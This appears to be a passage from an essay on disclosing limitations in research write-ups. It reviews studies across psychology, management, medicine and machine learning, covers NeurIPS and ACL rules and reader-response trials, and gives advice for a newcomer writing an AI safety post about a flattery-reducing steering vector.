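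Puhan and colleagues recommend stating the main one or two limitations in a single sentence of the abstract, straight after the results. The newcomer can follow this advice by giving the confidence interval in the same sentence as the drop from 70 to 45 per cent. Her title already limits the claim to one model and one kind of request. She should mention the shorter answers in her chart's caption, since people may share the chart without the text, and leave the untried baselines for the section at the end. If the forum shows the opening lines as a preview, she can put her epistemic status note after the first paragraph, as one LessWrong user does.

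## Whether authors disclose limitations and whether readers take notice

Published articles seldom mention statistical limitations such as a small sample. *What Limitations Are Reported in Short Articles in Social and Personality Psychology?* (Clarke, Schiavone and Vazire, 2023) examined 440 articles published by one journal between 2010 and 2020 and sorted the 831 limitations reported in them by the four kinds of validity. The articles mentioned threats to external validity most often and threats to statistical conclusion validity least often.

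The neglect of statistics is surprising because psychologists spent much of that decade arguing about weak statistics, after many well-known findings had failed to replicate. Perhaps they had started to use larger samples and had fewer statistical limitations to report. The count can't show whether this happened, because it includes only the limitations that authors disclosed.

Half of the articles had a subsection on limitations. Those articles reported 2.6 limitations on average, compared with 1.2 in the others. A heading may prompt authors to think of more problems, or authors with more to admit may be more likely to add one.

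Management researchers rarely mention statistical problems either. Brutus, Aguinis and Wassmer (2013), in *Self-Reported Limitations and Future Directions in Scholarly Reports*, examined 1,276 articles from five leading journals. Of these, 43.8 per cent reported threats to internal validity and 7.4 per cent reported threats to statistical conclusion validity. The share of articles stating at least one limitation was 62.5 per cent across the whole period, and rose from 44.6 per cent in 1982 to 82.9 per cent in 2007. Research designs in the field changed little over those years, so the rise probably occurred because authors and reviewers had come to expect articles to admit limitations, not because the studies had become worse.

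Brutus and colleagues also checked whether the reported limitations matched the study designs. Authors who had observed people or firms without running an experiment were more likely to admit problems with their measurements. But this correlation, the strongest they found, was just 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Medical authors often disclose limitations without tempering their conclusions. *All That Glitters Isn't Gold* (ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues, 2013) assessed 300 biomedical papers from 2007 and found no limitations in 27 per cent and a median of three in the rest. Of the 219 papers that acknowledged any, 183 (84 per cent) did not temper their conclusions as a result. Only 5 per cent of all the papers mentioned a limitation in the abstract.

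Ter Riet and colleagues also describe an older study of manuscripts submitted to a medical journal. Of 34 aspects of quality, acknowledgement of limitations was the weakest at submission. Peer review improved it considerably, but it remained among the weaker aspects. A blog post gets no such review unless the writer asks a colleague to read the draft.

None of these counts covers AI safety posts, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to them. The closest data come from machine learning papers. For *BAGELS*, Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues (2025) collected papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and ACL, its counterpart for language processing, and a smaller set from biology and medicine. Using a language model, they extracted an average of eight limitations per paper from the authors' text and ten from the public reviews, where available. The average of eight can't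 be compared with the one or two per article in management and psychology, because a model may split one paragraph into several limitations where a human coder would count one.

### Why authors hold back

For the REAL ML worksheet, Smith and colleagues interviewed 20 machine learning researchers and six people from neighbouring fields, and surveyed four more researchers. Over half of the participants mentioned the fear that disclosing limitations would get a paper rejected. One said that a paper could be rejected for mentioning too few limitations or too many. This person disclosed only a few, even when they knew of others, to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Another included three or four per paper on average, partly for the same reason.

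Two of the less experienced researchers said their advisers had told them they listed too many limitations. Some junior researchers thought they overemphasised limitations because they lacked confidence, which they connected with being a woman in a male-dominated field or with writing in a second language. More experienced researchers were more confident, sometimes without good reason. Two who said they had no trouble recognising limitations could define them only in terms such as "lack of generalizability".

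Smith and colleagues recruited most of the researchers on Twitter, and people who volunteer for a study of limitations probably care about them more than most researchers do. If so, the interviews may understate how reluctant other researchers are to disclose limitations.

Researchers in other fields have the same fear. Puhan and colleagues write that biomedical authors believe transparency beyond some point lowers the chance of acceptance, perhaps to zero. Those authors may be wrong. By 2007, more than four in five articles in the leading management journals stated a limitation, so disclosure did not prevent publication there. A study would also have to include rejected manuscripts to show whether disclosure lowers the odds.

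One of Smith and colleagues' participants, a psychologist, objected on principle that warning about things nobody has tested could discourage future work or even do harm. They compared such warnings to health warnings for pregnant women that went unchecked for decades and turned out to be unfounded. Another participant took the opposite view and wanted authors to make every "I don't know" explicit, along with the conditions under which they do know.

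The objection is a good one against speculation. If the newcomer wrote, without evidence, that her vector might make the model hostile to users, she could put people off a useful method. But "I did not try a random vector of equal size" is a fact about her project. She also says how the result would affect her claim, so a reader continuing the work knows which experiment to run first. An author can meet most of the objection by reporting what she did not do and warning of a particular failure only when she has a reason to expect it.

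### What conferences ask for

In 2022, Smith and colleagues knew of no major machine learning venue that required a limitations section. The year before, NeurIPS had introduced a checklist that encouraged authors to discuss limitations, preferably under a separate heading. The 2025 version still encouraged, but did not require, a separate section. It noted that authors might fear that disclosing limitations would lead to rejection, and said the organisers would instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about them.

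ACL's reviewing system went further. By 2025 it required a section headed "Limitations" and rejected papers without one before review. The section did not count towards the page limit, which removed another obstacle Smith and colleagues' participants had complained about. ACL's guidance also told reviewers not to simply copy the disclosed limitations into their list of weaknesses. Reviewers who thought a limitation undermined the paper had to explain why.

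A rule requiring a limitations section doesn't guarantee a useful one. Al Azher and colleagues say that authors who have to include limitations sometimes resort to generic or irrelevant ones. They cite Ross and Bibler Zaidi's article on medical education for this, but the article predates these rules, so it can't show how machine learning authors have responded to them.

The instructions to reviewers may matter more. *Aspiring to greater intellectual humility in science* (2021) argues that research practice gives authors little incentive to admit flaws, and that peer reviewers are in the best position to change this. A mentor who selects applicants has the same power. If he tells them in advance that he will credit a specific, well-explained limitation, they have less reason to hide it.

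### Whether readers change their minds

The most direct evidence is a randomised trial, *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (2014). The researchers chose 30 abstracts of systematic reviews, which pool the existing studies on a question. All 30 concluded in favour of a medical treatment. The researchers made two versions of each abstract, one without limitations and one with a limitations statement of at most two sentences just before the conclusion. The statement began "This review is limited by", had a median length of 27 words, and covered problems such as bias in the underlying studies or too few patients.

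They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read a single abstract, half with the limitations statement and half without. The clinicians did not know what the researchers were testing. Those who saw the limitations rated their confidence in the results at 4.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.6 for the others, a difference of 0.19 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.37 to 0.74). The researchers also found no clear difference in how rigorous the review seemed, how much readers trusted its conclusion, or whether they thought the treatment could help patients.

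The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop of one point, and the interval makes a drop that large unlikely. The interval is compatible with a drop of about 0.7 points, no change, or a small rise. So the trial is good evidence that a short statement of this kind has little effect on readers like these.

But these readers were unusual in that all had published clinical research and more than half had worked on a systematic review. Even without the statement, their confidence was below the middle of the scale, perhaps because they assumed the usual flaws were present. Less experienced readers might have learned more from the statement. *The Impact of Information Presentation and Cognitive Dissonance* cites experiments in which university students read media articles about health research. The results were consistent with the idea that stating limitations makes findings seem more tentative.

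The wording may also have contributed. The statement was neutral and factual, and the conclusion after it still favoured the treatment. Lingard would probably call this a confession, since readers had to work out what the flaws meant for the result. The newcomer, by contrast, begins her section by saying that her sample is too small to show that the vector works. The trial doesn't show how readers would respond to that, and the researchers didn't test full articles or reports of single experiments.

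They also did not ask readers to recall the limitations. Some clinicians may have skipped the statement, while others may have read it and decided that the limitations weren't serious. An author would need to make the caveat more prominent in the first case and explain its consequences better in the second.

Changing the claim itself can have a much larger effect. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, compared news stories with and without spin, which is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. In the trial on pre-clinical studies, which are done before any tests on patients, 300 patients and carers from a large online community rated how likely the treatment was to help. The average rating was 7.5 out of 10 with spin and 5.8 without it.

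This difference of 1.7 points is about nine times the one in the clinicians' trial. The comparison is rough, because patients may be easier to sway than clinicians and the two groups read different kinds of text. Even so, an author with an hour left should correct an overstated title or conclusion before refining the list of limitations. Most of the biomedical authors in ter Riet and colleagues' sample named their limitations but left their conclusions unchanged.

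### Whether admitting a weakness costs trust

Authors worry about how readers will judge them as well as their results. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two experiments in which members of the public read an interview with an invented psychologist about one of his earlier studies. In the first experiment, he said either that he now doubted the findings because the study had weaknesses or that it had none. Readers who saw him admit doubts rated his integrity and goodwill higher than the other readers did, but the two groups' ratings of his expertise and the credibility of his future research did not differ.

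This left it unclear whether admitting doubt had helped him or denying it had hurt him. In the second experiment, Altenmüller and colleagues therefore added a version in which he said nothing either way. The 288 readers rated the credibility of his future research on a six-point scale:

| What the researcher said about his earlier findings | Average credibility |
|---|---|
| He had some doubts and considered them preliminary | 4.28 |
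| Nothing about doubts | 4.24 |
| He had no doubts and considered them definite | 3.63 |

Admitting doubt made no clear difference to his credibility compared with saying nothing, but denying doubt lowered it. Ratings of his expertise and integrity followed the same pattern. This counts against the dismissive style of limitations section that Lingard describes.

However, the experiment gives an author no selfish reason to prefer disclosure to silence. The readers who heard nothing about doubts couldn't find out what was wrong with the study, whereas a research mentor can read the code, notice the missing baseline and wonder why the applicant didn't mention it. The psychologist's doubts were also vague, and readers might have reacted less generously if he had admitted that his main result could be due to chance.

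*The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 2,034 participants in total. In the first, people who saw scientists as more willing to admit the limits of their knowledge also considered them more trustworthy. This is only a correlation, and people who already trust scientists may think well of them in other ways too.

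### Language models as critics and summarisers

An author who can't find a colleague to read the draft may ask a language model what is missing. Al Azher and colleagues tested this by removing the limitations sections from papers and having models write new ones. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, matched 58 per cent of the limitations the authors had stated, and 67 per cent when it could also search passages from 100 other papers.

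Only 20 per cent of its other suggestions matched a limitation that the authors had stated, or 46 per cent with the search. The rest may have been irrelevant, or real problems that the authors had missed or left out. Reviewers' comments help to distinguish these cases. When the model was given the full papers, 57 per cent of its suggestions matched something a reviewer had written.

These figures are rough. Al Azher and colleagues give the same 58 and 20 per cent for ACL papers in one table and for NeurIPS papers in another. When they combined the reviewers' comments with the limitations the authors had stated themselves, the share of matching suggestions fell from 57 to 43 per cent, even though a longer list should offer more chances of a match. They counted two limitations as a match if they were similar in content or topic, so a model could score well with stock phrases. They warn that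 models favour safe suggestions, such as that the sample is small.

Much stronger models have appeared since and would probably do better, but no model can find a problem that left no trace in the material it receives. If the newcomer pastes in only her draft, a good model may well suggest a system prompt baseline, but it can't detect that her first vector garbled the answers unless the draft mentions it. She should also give it her notes and code, and check each suggestion against what she did.

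Readers also use models, often to summarise work they have no time to read. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models made the findings sound broader than the original texts did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The three worst did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

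Newer models tended to do worse than older ones in that study, though all of them predate today's models. The newcomer can test a current model by asking it to summarize her post in three sentences. If the summary reports the drop in flattery without the confidence interval, she can rewrite her opening to make the two harder to separate.
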